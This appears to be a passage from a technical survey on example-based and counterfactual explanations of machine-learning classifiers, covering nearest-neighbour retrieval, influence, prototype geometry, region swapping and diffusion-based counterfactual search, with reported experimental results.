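In a space with many dimensions, the nearest point can be almost as far away as the farthest. If 10,000 points and a query point all have random coordinates between 0 and 1, then in two dimensions the nearest point is typically about 0.005 from the query and the farthest about 1. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a small colour photograph, the average distance is 22.6, the nearest point is about 21.8 away and the farthest about 23.5. The farthest is only 8% farther than the nearest because each distance combines thousands of independent differences, and the large and small ones balance out. A slight change to the distance measure can then produce a different nearest neighbour.

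A second problem is hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. In the same example, a uniformly grey image, with 0.5 at every coordinate, is about 16 away from every other image. The usual nearest neighbour is 21.8 away, so the grey image becomes the nearest neighbour of all 10,000. Even reducing the contrast of one random image by 10% brings it to an average distance of 21.5 from the rest and makes it the nearest neighbour of most of them. Someone who saw this image retrieved for one query might think the two had something in common, when the image is unusual only in lying closer to the centre.

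Photographs are less extreme, because their pixels depend on one another. Embeddings have fewer dimensions, but their space can still be sparsely filled. Using 50,000 training images and embeddings of at least 512 numbers, Schneider found that a single neighbour improved the predictions more than several did. He attributes this to the later neighbours being too dissimilar.

Some measures of similarity create hubs of another kind. The dot product multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, so it favours long embeddings. For example, the dot product of (1, 1) with the very similar (1, 1.1) is 2.1, but with (10, −5), which points in a different direction, it is 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, giving 0.999 and 0.32, so the more similar embedding ranks first. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020)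 reports experiments in which measures related to the dot product retrieved the same few extreme training images for many unrelated queries.

### Similar examples and influential ones

It is tempting to read a neighbour as a cause, as if the network had called this image a cat because it had learned from that one. Influence is a separate quantity. The influence of a training example on a query is the amount by which the network's loss on the query would rise if the network were trained again without that example:

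influence = loss on the query without the example − loss on the query with it

Retraining once for every training image takes too long, so in practice researchers estimate the difference from gradients.

The training example most similar to the query may have almost no influence on the network's answer. If the training data contain two copies of the query, removing one barely matters because the other remains. An example that looks quite different, perhaps with a wrong label, can shift the decision boundary enough to change the answer. The cursive 6s labelled as 0s are a plausible cause of the network's mistake, but confirming this would require removing or relabelling them and retraining the network.

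Hanawa and colleagues compared measures of both kinds on images, texts and tables, using three tests. The first checks whether the measure depends on the model. It ranks the training examples by similarity to a query, once with the trained network and once with a network with random weights. The two rankings should be almost unrelated. The second checks whether the nearest training example has the label that the network predicts for the query.

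For the third test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a network to distinguish only those two. If cats and frogs both belong to the first class, the nearest neighbour of a cat should still be a cat. The table gives the averages for five of their fourteen measures.

| Measure of similarity | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class after merging |
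|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between inputs | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Straight-line distance at the last hidden layer | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity over all hidden layers | Not on all data | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Searching for neighbours in the last hidden layer works much better than searching in the raw input for finding examples of the same class, but no better for finding another cat when the query is a cat. This fits Schneider's account, in which the late layers keep the predicted class and lose finer distinctions.

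Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure in the table, which counts two examples as similar if training on either one would push the network's weights in the same direction. Its near-perfect score in the second test follows partly from how it is defined. They show that, for a linear classifier, the measure is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones). With only two classes, the second cosine is +1 if the classes match and −1 if they don't. The third test is stronger evidence, because comparing the errors alone did no better than chance there.

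The second test also rewards measures that confirm the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues justify it by pointing out that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and using a dog to explain why something was classified as a cat looks like a mistake. But someone checking a classifier wants to know when the closest examples have other labels. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours treats such a conflict as a warning, while a measure that passes the test 99.6% of the time will almost never return a conflicting example. The low scores for influence don't mean that it failed to find influential examples, since an influential example doesn't have to belong to the query's class.

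### Classifiers that decide by distance

In some classifiers, the neighbours determine the answer. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, whose positions are learned in training. It gives each input the class of the closest prototype. Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, show that counterfactuals for such a classifier can be found without a search, provided that the classifier and the counterfactuals use the same distance and it behaves like straight-line distance.

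Let p⁺ be the closest prototype to the query x, and p⁻ the closest one from the desired class. The boundary between them consists of all points equally far from both, which form a flat surface halfway between. The distance from x to this surface is

(d(x, p⁻)² − d(x, p⁺)²) / (2 · d(p⁺, p⁻))

For example, take the query (3, 3) with p⁺ at (3, 1) and p⁻ at (1, 1). The squared distances from the query are 4 and 8, and the prototypes are 2 apart, so the surface is (8 − 4)/4 = 1 away. It is the line where the first coordinate equals 2. Kaden and colleagues propose three points on it as counterfactuals:

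- The closest point to the query is (2, 3), which is the smallest change.
- The point on the straight path from the query to p⁻ is (2, 2). It makes the query more like a typical member of the other class.
- The midpoint between the prototypes is (2, 1). It ignores the exact position of the query, which can help if the measurements are noisy.

All three are exact ties, so the input must move slightly further to change class. The result also needs checking, because a third prototype may be closer. For example, if there were a prototype of another class at (1, 3.5), the query would keep its class, but the point (2, 3) would be assigned to the class of the added prototype. Kaden and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with three prototypes per class, and the three counterfactuals for the same digit looked substantially different. The geometry does not require any of them to resemble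 a digit that someone might write.

Moving a prototype in such a classifier can change the answer. If a network makes the prediction and a separate program retrieves neighbours afterwards, deleting those neighbours from the collection changes only the explanation. Schneider's method lies between these two. It averages the network's output for the query with its outputs for the three nearest training images, giving the query a weight of 88% and each neighbour 4%. The neighbours therefore contribute to the prediction but seldom change it. In his largest test, averaging changed the predicted class for only about 1% of the photographs.

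A classifier's answer can be hard to understand even when the neighbours shown are the true reason for it. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores all the training examples and gives the query the majority label of the closest k. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing these k examples is of little help when each has hundreds of features, because the user can't tell which features matter. An alternative is to show the smallest change to the query that would change its label. For their example, a black-and-white image of a 4, the smallest change that makes the classifier answer 9 is to 13 of the 784 pixels, and those pixels mark where the two digits differ in structure.

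The difficulty of computing such a counterfactual depends on the distance measure. For straight-line distance, Barceló and colleagues prove that a program can find one in time that grows polynomially with the size of the data, as long as k is fixed. This is possible when k = 1 because the boundary between any two stored examples is flat, so the region belonging to each example has flat sides. The program can use a routine calculation to find the point closest to the query in the region of each stored example of the other class, then keep the closest of these points. This method also accounts for interference from third prototypes.

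If the distance is instead the sum of the changes, or the number of yes-or-no features that differ, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer, whatever values the other features take, is also hard under every distance studied. With k = 1, general-purpose solvers nevertheless computed explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes, even for the NP-hard problems.

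## Using generated and retrieved examples together

A retrieved example has a label but differs from the query in many ways. A generated example can differ from the query in just one property, but it has no label, and the classifier may be responding to a flaw in the image. Several methods combine the two by starting from a real example and generating only what the collection lacks.

### How few real examples are close enough

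Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features. Their example is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man who weighs 80 kg and drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over it. A good counterfactual is an otherwise identical man who drank the six units over an hour and a half and was under the limit. A woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal was also under the limit, but any of the four differences could be the reason.

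One study paired cases from different classes in 20 datasets that are common in research on case-based reasoning. In 19 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In 15, more than 99% of the pairs differed in more than four features.

This count is strict, because it treats two incomes that differ by a penny as different. Ignoring differences of up to 1% produced more good pairs, but they usually remained very rare. Good counterfactuals are still less scarce than the share of pairs suggests, because a query needs only one good partner among hundreds or thousands of cases. With small differences ignored, about 11% of the cases in five datasets had one.

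Keane and Smyth use existing good pairs as patterns for new ones. For a query without a good counterfactual, their program finds the pair with the member most similar to the query. In the one or two features where the pair differs, it replaces the query's values with those of the other member, then runs the model on the result. This raised the share of queries with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%. If the predicted class doesn't change, the program tries the values of those features from each of the query's neighbours in the other class in turn, which raised the share to just under 94%.

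Every value in the new counterfactual comes from a real case, although the combination may not occur in reality. Keane and Smyth did not test the results on people. Their limit of two features comes from research on how people learn categories, not from research on explanations.

### Bisecting between the query and a real example

In the toy example, the nearest unlike neighbour of the query (2, 2) is the training point (0.8, 0.7), at a distance of 1.77. Its score is −1.1, so it lies some way past the boundary. A program can find a closer counterfactual by bisecting the straight line between the query and this neighbour. It classifies the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats.

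| Midpoint | Score | Class | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.35) | 1.45 | A | From here to (0.8, 0.7) |
| (1.1, 1.03) | 0.18 | A | From here to (0.8, 0.7) |
| (0.95, 0.86) | −0.46 | B | From (1.1, 1.03) to here |
| (1.03, 0.94) | −0.14 | B | From (1.1, 1.03) to here |

The midpoints approach the boundary at about (1.06, 0.98), which is 1.39 from the query. Bisection needs only the classifier's predictions, and ten predictions locate the crossing to within 0.002. The number needed hardly depends on the input's dimension, because the search runs along a single line.

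The direction of the line comes from the real example, so the counterfactual changes the same features in the same proportions. Here shape falls by 0.94 and brightness by 1.02, which again doesn't show that brightness matters three times as much as shape. Finding that out requires trying other directions around the crossing. A program can classify random points on both sides of the crossing and fit a straight line that separates the two classes. The fitted line will be close to x1 + 3·x2 = 4, and its weights show the shortcut.

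Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, do this for images in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The user chooses attributes, such as "smiling", and supplies images with labels for them. A small model learns to predict each attribute from an image's code, and its weights give the direction in latent space that makes the attribute more likely. The explanation then takes three steps:

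1. Encode the query and select the nearest training examples from the other class, up to 1,000 of them. Bisect the line from the query to each one, decoding every midpoint into an image for the classifier. Keep the crossing closest to the query.
2. Generate 500 codes around this crossing by moving in random mixtures of the attribute directions, then decode and classify them.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's answers from the attributes.

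The first step is to try many real examples, because the nearest one may not lead to the nearest boundary crossing. The final model's weights show which attributes matter most at this part of the boundary.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested the method on computer-drawn flowers, whose class depended on two known linear rules about features such as petal length and colour. On average over 50 flowers, the linear model agreed with the classifier on 97.0% of the generated images. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with those of the better-matching rule, where 1 would mean the same proportions. The similarity was 0.72 for a variant of LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to a classifier's probabilities for random variations of the query.

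They also explained a classifier that separates smiling women from everyone else in celebrity photographs. Its answers depended not only on gender and smiling but also on whether the mouth was open and whether the photograph was blurred. A map of influential pixels could not have shown the effect of blur, because blur has no location. But variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred images, so blurring some real photographs would be a useful way to confirm the effect.

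Vlassopoulos and colleagues explained only images for which the classifier's prediction stayed the same after the autoencoder encoded and decoded them with no other changes. This was true of 90% of the flowers and 91% of the faces, so about one image in ten has no explanation. The attributes can also overlap. If all the men in the user's examples have short hair and all the women have long hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length. The toy generator has the same problem because its single code always changes shape and brightness together.

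### Counterfactuals connected to real examples

A classifier's answers in regions without training data can be artifacts of how it was trained. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a counterfactual should not come from such a region. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real, correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. A physician could then trace the explanation back to an actual medical case.

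Suppose the toy classifier also predicted B inside a circle of radius 0.1 around (1.8, 1.8). The closest counterfactual to the query would then lie at the edge of this circle, 0.18 away. It would be realistic, because it would lie on the data line. But every path from it to a training point of class B would pass through class A, so it would be unjustified.

To find out how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues filled the neighbourhood of each query with random points, out to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They linked points of that class that lay within a small distance ε of each other, so that a chain of links approximated a continuous path. If no chain connected a group of points to a training example, they widened the neighbourhood until the group joined one or stopped growing.

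In five tests on small datasets, between 29% and 81% of the queries had some unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on queries where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals returned were justified, depending on the method and the data. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods that moved farther past the boundary did better because they were less likely to stop in a small pocket. This is another reason not to insist on the smallest possible change.

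The requirement excludes isolated pockets but not adversarial examples. A linear classifier with two classes has one region for each, so all of its counterfactuals are justified as long as it correctly classifies one training example in the other class. These include photographs with invisible changes to every pixel. Laugel and colleagues mention that adversarial examples also seemed to meet the definition in their ongoing experiments. On the other hand, the requirement keeps the toy point (2, 0.5), which exposes the shortcut but would fail a test of realism.

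Laugel and colleagues leave images and other data with many dimensions to future work. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, any feasible number of random points would lie so far apart that a link between two of them could jump over several boundaries. A generator allows a weaker check. One can encode the counterfactual and a real example of its class, move from one code to the other in small steps, and classify the image generated at each step. If all the images have the same class, the counterfactual is probably justified, although a narrow strip of another class could lie between two steps. If some have a different class, the check is inconclusive, because another path might stay within the class.

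### Swapping regions between images

A program can take content from a retrieved image instead of generating it. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) choose a second photograph that the network puts in the target class and look for the fewest regions they would have to copy from it into the query to change the query's class.

They make the swap partway through the network, where the photograph has become a grid of cells. For their classifier of birds, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. If h is the query's grid and h′ that of the second photograph, the altered grid is

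h* = (1 − a) ∘ h + a ∘ P h′

The list a contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep. P rearranges the cells of the second photograph, so one beak can replace another even if they are in different positions, and ∘ means multiplication cell by cell. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the program tries all 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes.

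In the toy classifier, each of the two measurements is a cell, and the program borrows values from the retrieved point (0.8, 0.7). Borrowing its shape gives (0.8, 2) with a score of 2.8, while borrowing its brightness gives (2, 0.7) with a score of 0.1. The program therefore borrows brightness first and then shape, which completes the change to B. The order of the swaps reveals the shortcut, which the retrieved point alone does not show.

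On photographs of 200 bird species, changing the classifier's answer took an average of 5.3 swaps when the target was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. The first region replaced in the query was the same for different photographs of the target species 78% of the time, so the explanation depends only moderately on which photograph the program retrieves. The first region was the same for different target species 42% of the time. A lower figure is desirable here because different species should require different changes.

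But the two swapped regions showed the same part of the bird only 20% of the time. In one case, the long legs of the second bird replaced the head of the first. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) restrict swaps to matching parts and choose the replacements from several photographs. They report that this made the explanations 27% more consistent in meaning than those of a competing method, and ten times faster to compute. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) use swaps to explain mistakes. Their program replaces the features that contribute most to the wrong answer with similar ones from 20 correctly classified images, until the answer is right. In a cactus wren that the network had mistaken for a roadrunner, the head supported the wrong answer and the area around the feet supported the right one.

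All these swaps happen inside the network. Goyal and colleagues also paste the borrowed region into the query's pixels, but only as an illustration, and the network classifies the altered grid instead. There may be no photograph that would produce this grid, because each cell also contains information about its surroundings. Classifying the pasted picture as well would show whether the explanation holds for an image people can see.

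### Borrowing pixel values from a scan

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, study what would make a classifier change its label for a scan from healthy to diseased. They alter the scan with borrowed pixel values and give the altered image to the classifier. They don't use a generator because a generated counterfactual may reflect the generator more than the classifier.

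The preparation uses a program called ReX on a collection of images in which the classifier does find disease. ReX covers parts of each image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the positive answer when everything else is hidden. In a stricter version, hiding only these pixels must also change the answer. To explain a negative scan, the method then proceeds as follows:

1. Retrieve the positive image with the smallest straight-line distance between its pixels and the query's.
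2. Look up the pixels that ReX found in it, and make a sorted list of their values.
3. Mark a small rectangle on the query at the position of those pixels, or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value in the list and run the classifier. If its answer is still negative, move the pixels further along the list.
5. If the image reaches a set distance from the query without a change of answer, try again with a larger rectangle.
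6. Once the answer changes, smooth the outline of the altered area.

The query receives the brightness values of the diseased tissue but not their arrangement, so the method is closer to tinting a patch of the scan with the tumour's colours than to transplanting the tumour. The published algorithm also smooths the image after the last check, so a user should run the classifier once more on the smoothed image.

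Kelly and colleagues tested the method on slices of brain scans from patients with slow-growing tumours and on photographs of skin lesions. They used every test image that the classifier had labelled negative, correctly or not. An altered image counted as a success if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. The table gives the results for the stricter version, which did best at small distances. LPIPS is a distance computed by a neural network to match human judgements of similarity, and SSIM is a formula that compares the structure of two images.

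| | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 560 | 277 |
| Success rate | 85% | 67% |
| Largest LPIPS distance allowed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Largest distance allowed by SSIM (1 − SSIM) | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Kelly and colleagues compared their method with a GAN, a diffusion model and a simple method that pastes the pixels found by ReX directly onto the query. The GAN changed the classifier's answer for most brain scans, but in pixel distance, each of its images was farther from the query than 99% of pairs of real scans are from each other. For skin lesions, all three alternatives succeeded more often once larger distances were allowed. Kelly and colleagues object that these successes came from drastic changes, such as replacing the entire lesion.

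The comparison favours methods that make small changes, which adversarial attacks do best. An ordinary attack on the pixels would probably succeed more often than any of these methods while changing the image much less. The results therefore show that the edits are small and effective, but not that they are informative.

Many of the edits are adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. A healthy brain with a tinted rectangle is still healthy, so a classifier that now reports a tumour is wrong. The exceptions are scans with a tumour that the classifier had missed, where the new answer is correct. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose harmless changes that trigger a diagnosis. An auditor should know about such changes, but also needs to know whether the classifier responds to tumour-like brightness in general or only to this patch on this scan.

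The method has some protection against such accidents. It changes one compact area, doesn't follow the classifier's gradient, and uses only values that mattered in a real positive image, so it can't create invisible patterns across the whole picture. But the classifier could still be responding to the rectangle's edges, or to any unusual patch in that position. Kelly and colleagues report no test that separates these possibilities, but there are two simple ones. The first is to tint the same area with values from a healthy scan. If this changes the answer just as often, the values from the positive image are not the reason. The second is to make the same edit in many other scans. If it changes the answer in most of them, it reveals something general about the classifier, even if every new answer is wrong.

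Kelly and colleagues also see an advantage in letting the user choose where the edit goes, but generators can allow this too. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) use the classifier to steer a generative model that can repaint only a region the user has marked.

### Predicting the classifier from a few examples

If examples explain a classifier, someone who has seen them should be able to predict its answers for other inputs. Mothilal and colleagues test this with a simple program in place of a person. Their method, DiCE, generates several counterfactuals for one query, favouring ones that differ from one another. The test uses a 1-nearest-neighbour rule, with only the query and the counterfactuals as examples, to predict the classifier's answers for 1,000 random inputs around the query.

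For the toy query (2, 2) and the counterfactual (0.9, 0.9), the rule puts its boundary halfway between them, on the line x1 + x2 = 2.9. It therefore predicts B for the training point (1.3, 1.4), which the classifier puts in A. Any counterfactual just past the classifier's boundary causes this error, because the halfway line falls too close to the query. Adding the semi-factual (1.1, 1.1) moves the rule's boundary to x1 + x2 = 2 and corrects the prediction. But the rule still weights shape and brightness equally, because all the examples lie on the data line, so it now predicts A for (2, 0.5), which the classifier puts in B.

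Mothilal and colleagues applied the test to four datasets about income, loans, credit and reoffending. They report the F1 score for the other class, which is high only if the rule finds most of the inputs in that class and wrongly assigns few others to it. With four counterfactuals and test inputs very close to the query, the rule scored 0.44 on the income data, while LIME, which learned from 5,000 samples, scored 0.19. The rule also did better than LIME in most other settings. The exception was the loan data with ten counterfactuals and test inputs again very close to the query, where the rule missed many inputs of the other class. Even there, 61% of the inputs it assigned to this class belonged to it, compared with 19% for LIME.

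The scores rose quickly with the first few examples, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two counterfactuals may be enough for a reasonable picture of the neighbourhood. In most cases, counterfactuals generated without favouring variety scored about as well. The test therefore gives little evidence that variety helps people predict the classifier, although varied counterfactuals may still offer a loan applicant more options.

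The rule is also a poor substitute for a person in some respects. It gives all features equal weight, whereas a person who sees that only income changed may conclude that income matters. Mothilal and colleagues call the rule a best case for how people might reason from the examples, and say that only a study with people can settle the question. For photographs, the rule would need an embedding to measure distance, and its score would depend on which embedding was used.

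### Checking a generated example against real ones

Real examples can help decide how far to trust a generated counterfactual. The following check needs the classifier, the generator, an encoder for it and a collection of real images with labels:

1. Encode and decode the query without changing it, and classify the result. If the answer is already different, discard the counterfactual, because the generator alone can change the classification.
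2. Retrieve the real images closest to the counterfactual, using an embedding that keeps the property in question. Note each one's predicted class, its label and its distance. Compare the distances with those between real images and their own nearest neighbours.
3. Move from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified real image of its predicted class, and classify the images along the way.
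4. Make the same change in other real images of the query's class, and count how often the answer changes.

The retrieved images and the path can give five results:

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The closest real images have the counterfactual's predicted class, and their labels agree | The classifier treats the counterfactual like real members of that class. The visible change is a good candidate for what it responds to. |
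| They have that predicted class, but their labels are the query's class | The classifier makes the same mistake on real images. Look for a shortcut, or for wrong labels. |
| They are close, but the classifier puts them in the query's class | The counterfactual is an exception. It may lie in a pocket, contain an adversarial pattern or be very near the boundary. |
| No real image is close | The collection cannot confirm or refute the counterfactual. It may be an artefact, or a combination that the data happen to lack. |
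| The path passes through another class | The counterfactual may lie in a pocket, but another path could still connect it to the real image. |

The fourth step helps to interpret all of these. A change that works on most other images is unlikely to be an accident, while one that works only on the query is weak evidence about the classifier in general. Even a change that works on many images may include differences the viewer doesn't notice. In the toy example, (0.9, 0.9) is 0.22 from the training point (0.8, 0.7), and the classifier puts both points, and every point between them, in B. Lowering shape and brightness together would also change the classifier's answer for many other inputs. The counterfactual therefore passes every step, but it does not show that brightness matters more than shape.

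The point (2, 0.5), which exposes the shortcut, has no training point within a distance of 1.1, so it gives the fourth result in the table. A researcher can check such a point, rather than discard it, by obtaining a real input of the same kind and seeing how the classifier labels it. Here, that would mean photographing an object of class A against a dark background.

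## Whether a generated example reflects the classifier or the generator

A generated counterfactual depends on the classifier, the generator and the search that connects them, so a visible change can come from any of the three. Kelly and colleagues avoid generators for this reason.

### Where a visible change comes from

Bender and colleagues explained a network that recognises blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Their search found two ways to change its output to "not blond", which were to darken the hair or to make the face look more male, for instance by adding a beard. Either change alone seemed to be enough, so the beard probably reflects the classifier. Blond hair and female faces go together in these photographs, and a generator that only reproduced this pattern would have darkened the hair whenever it added a beard.

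The generator can also change the classifier's answer by itself. When Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to portraits and removed it without steering, the answer changed for 8.6% of them. Usually the classifier and the generator both influence the result. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested a diffusion autoencoder that edits every portrait in a single direction, the one that changes the hair-colour classifier's score fastest. One edit changed hair colour, apparent gender and make-up together. The classifier may well rely on gender, but the make-up may have changed only because it occurs with the other two in the photographs. Changing the make-up alone and classifying the result would show whether the classifier responds to it.

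Results on a synthetic dataset called Square show how the search method influences the generated examples. Each image shows a square on a plain background, and the correct class depends on the square's brightness. In the training images, the background's brightness also nearly always matches the class and is easier to pick up, so the network learned to rely on it. DiME changed the network's answer for 31.9% of the images, but scored zero on a measure of how often the background was the feature that changed. Another search, using the same kind of diffusion model, changed the answer for every image and mostly changed the background. Someone who saw only DiME's images would conclude that the network relies on the square's brightness. A search that penalises large changes may avoid altering the background because doing so changes most of the pixels.

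### Features the generator cannot draw

A missing change is harder to notice than a spurious one. The retina generator trained without the classifier failed obviously, because it never produced an image that was classified as diseased. Such a failure is easy to miss when the classifier also responds to something the generator can draw.

Suppose a generator for the toy data can change an object's shape but not the background. From the query (2, 2), shape would have to fall to −2, far outside the data, so the search visibly fails. From (1.1, 1.1), lowering shape to just under 0.7 changes the answer to B. This counterfactual is valid, close to the query and easy to read. But it changes only shape, although brightness has three times the weight and would have needed to fall by only 0.13.

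The fireboat experiment may contain failures of this kind. Bender, Kunz and colleagues made 444 water-jet edits that flipped the classifier's linear copy, but only 109 of them also flipped the real classifier. In the other 335 cases, either the linear copy was wrong or the decoder did not draw enough of the change, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Far fewer predicted flips still occurred after decoding for everyday photographs than for faces or squares. One of the two techniques for recovering a photograph's noise also smooths away fine detail, which would hide a classifier's reliance on texture.

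An edit can also fail to change the classifier's answer even when the generator has drawn it perfectly. If a classifier relies about equally on hair colour and gender, changing one leaves the other, which still favours the original class. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the edited feature.

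*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as heartbeat recordings. It divides a signal into named stretches, describes each by a few features and regenerates the signal from these descriptions. To help detect missing features, it reports the classifier's score for the original signal minus its score for the regenerated one. A large difference means that the descriptions leave out something the classifier uses.

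The same comparison works for photographs, and it is stricter than checking whether the predicted class stays the same after encoding and decoding. If a generator turned the toy query (2, 2) into (2, 1.4), the classifier would still predict A, but the score would fall from 4 to 2.2. A small difference in score shows only that the generator can keep a feature already in the image, not that it can add the feature to an image that lacks it.

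### How the smooth counterfactual explorer searches

Bender and colleagues designed the smooth counterfactual explorer to make the search less dependent on accidents of the boundary. Since such accidents also occur among realistic images, a diffusion model alone doesn't remove them, and the explorer follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the classifier's answers, which is called distillation. Its training images include blends of two images and adversarially altered ones, which make its score change more evenly.
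2. Add noise to the query, remove it with the diffusion model, and use the copy's gradient to move the image a small step towards the other class.
3. Undo any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same query. Restore the original pixels wherever the image has hardly changed.
4. Run the original classifier. If its answer has changed, keep the image. Otherwise, return to step 2.
5. Start again from the query to look for a different counterfactual.

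Suppose a classifier responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the third step prevents the next search from removing it again, so the search has to change the hat or the background. The procedure usually finds one or two distinct counterfactuals per image.

### The measures

Bender and colleagues compared the explorer with other methods on several measures. The flip rate is the share of images for which a method changes the classifier's answer. The carry-over rate is the share of those flips that also occur in another network, distilled from the classifier with new random starting weights. This rate is meant to exclude changes that exploit one particular set of weights.

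Two more measures concern what changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the reason for them: each counterfactual should ideally change a single concept, and the set for one image should together reveal all the features that matter. Let Δ be the list of changes in an image's meaningful properties, such as blondness or age. Then

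sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

diversity = 1 − cosine similarity of Δ₁ and Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ belong to two counterfactuals for the same image. In the toy example, moving from (2, 2) to (0.9, 0.9) has a sparsity of 0 because both properties change equally. Moving to (2, 0.6) has a sparsity of 1. Two counterfactuals on the data line have a diversity of 0, while one that changes only shape and one that changes only brightness have a diversity of 1.

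The last measure is the share of the classifier's errors that repair removes. Repair works as it did for the freight cars, except that a simulated user who knows the correct answers picks out the counterfactuals in which only the shortcut has changed. In the test images, the shortcut does not have its usual association with the class. If accuracy on them rises from 80% to 90%, repair has removed half of the errors, so the gain is 50%.

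### The comparison

In one test, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to the corner of celebrity photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling. In another, they selected microscope slides of tissue so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth.

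| Images | Method | Flip rate | Flips that carry over | Images with a flip that carries over | Errors removed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with a tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 37.8% |
| Faces with a tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Faces with a tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Faces with a tag | Explorer | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Tissue slides | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
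| Tissue slides | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | −3.8% |
| Tissue slides | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 16.3% |
| Tissue slides | Explorer | 53.0% | 100% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

DiME has a high flip rate on both collections, but using its images to repair the classifiers barely helped on the tagged faces and made the tissue classifier slightly worse. Explanations can therefore be useless even when the flip rate is high. The explorer's lead is large on the faces but much smaller on the slides, where the explorer produced no counterfactual for nearly half of the images.

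The explorer's advantage also depends on the classifier. For a different type of network trained on the same tagged faces, only 63.9% of the explorer's flips carried over and repair removed 30.9% of the errors, although this was still the best result of the four methods. On ordinary photographs of smiles, without the tag, ACE flipped 99% of the images and 98% of those flips carried over, compared with 81% and 92.6% for the explorer. The explorer's two counterfactuals for the same smile differed from each other much more than ACE's did, with a diversity of 73% against 19%.

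Bender and colleagues then removed one part of the explorer at a time and tested it on Square.

| Part removed | Flip rate | Flips that carry over | Sparsity | Diversity | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
| Restoring unchanged areas | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
| Smooth copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 37.0% | 0% |
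| Blocking repeated changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Without the smooth copy, the search hardly ever reached the other class, so smoothing helps the search make progress on Square. Too few flips remained to tell whether smoothing also prevents adversarial changes, which was its original purpose. Variety mattered little for repair, perhaps because Square has a single shortcut.

The carry-over test may favour the explorer, since it searches on one distilled copy of the original network and the test uses another. The two copies may share a smooth boundary that the original lacks, which would make a change found on one more likely to work on the other. DiME and ACE follow the original's gradient, so they would not have this advantage. The ablation suggests the advantage is limited, because without the diffusion model the explorer still searched on a distilled copy, but fewer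 than half of its flips carried over. A fairer test would use networks trained from scratch on the original labels.

Menadjiev and colleagues call a similar problem teaching to the test. They scored explanations by removing parts of a signal and observing the classifier. On one synthetic dataset, their own method scored 0.87 when the realistic generator it uses filled the gaps, and −0.18 when a neutral procedure filled them. On heartbeat data, the scores were 0.83 and 0.37. They report both scores for every method, which is sensible for counterfactuals too.

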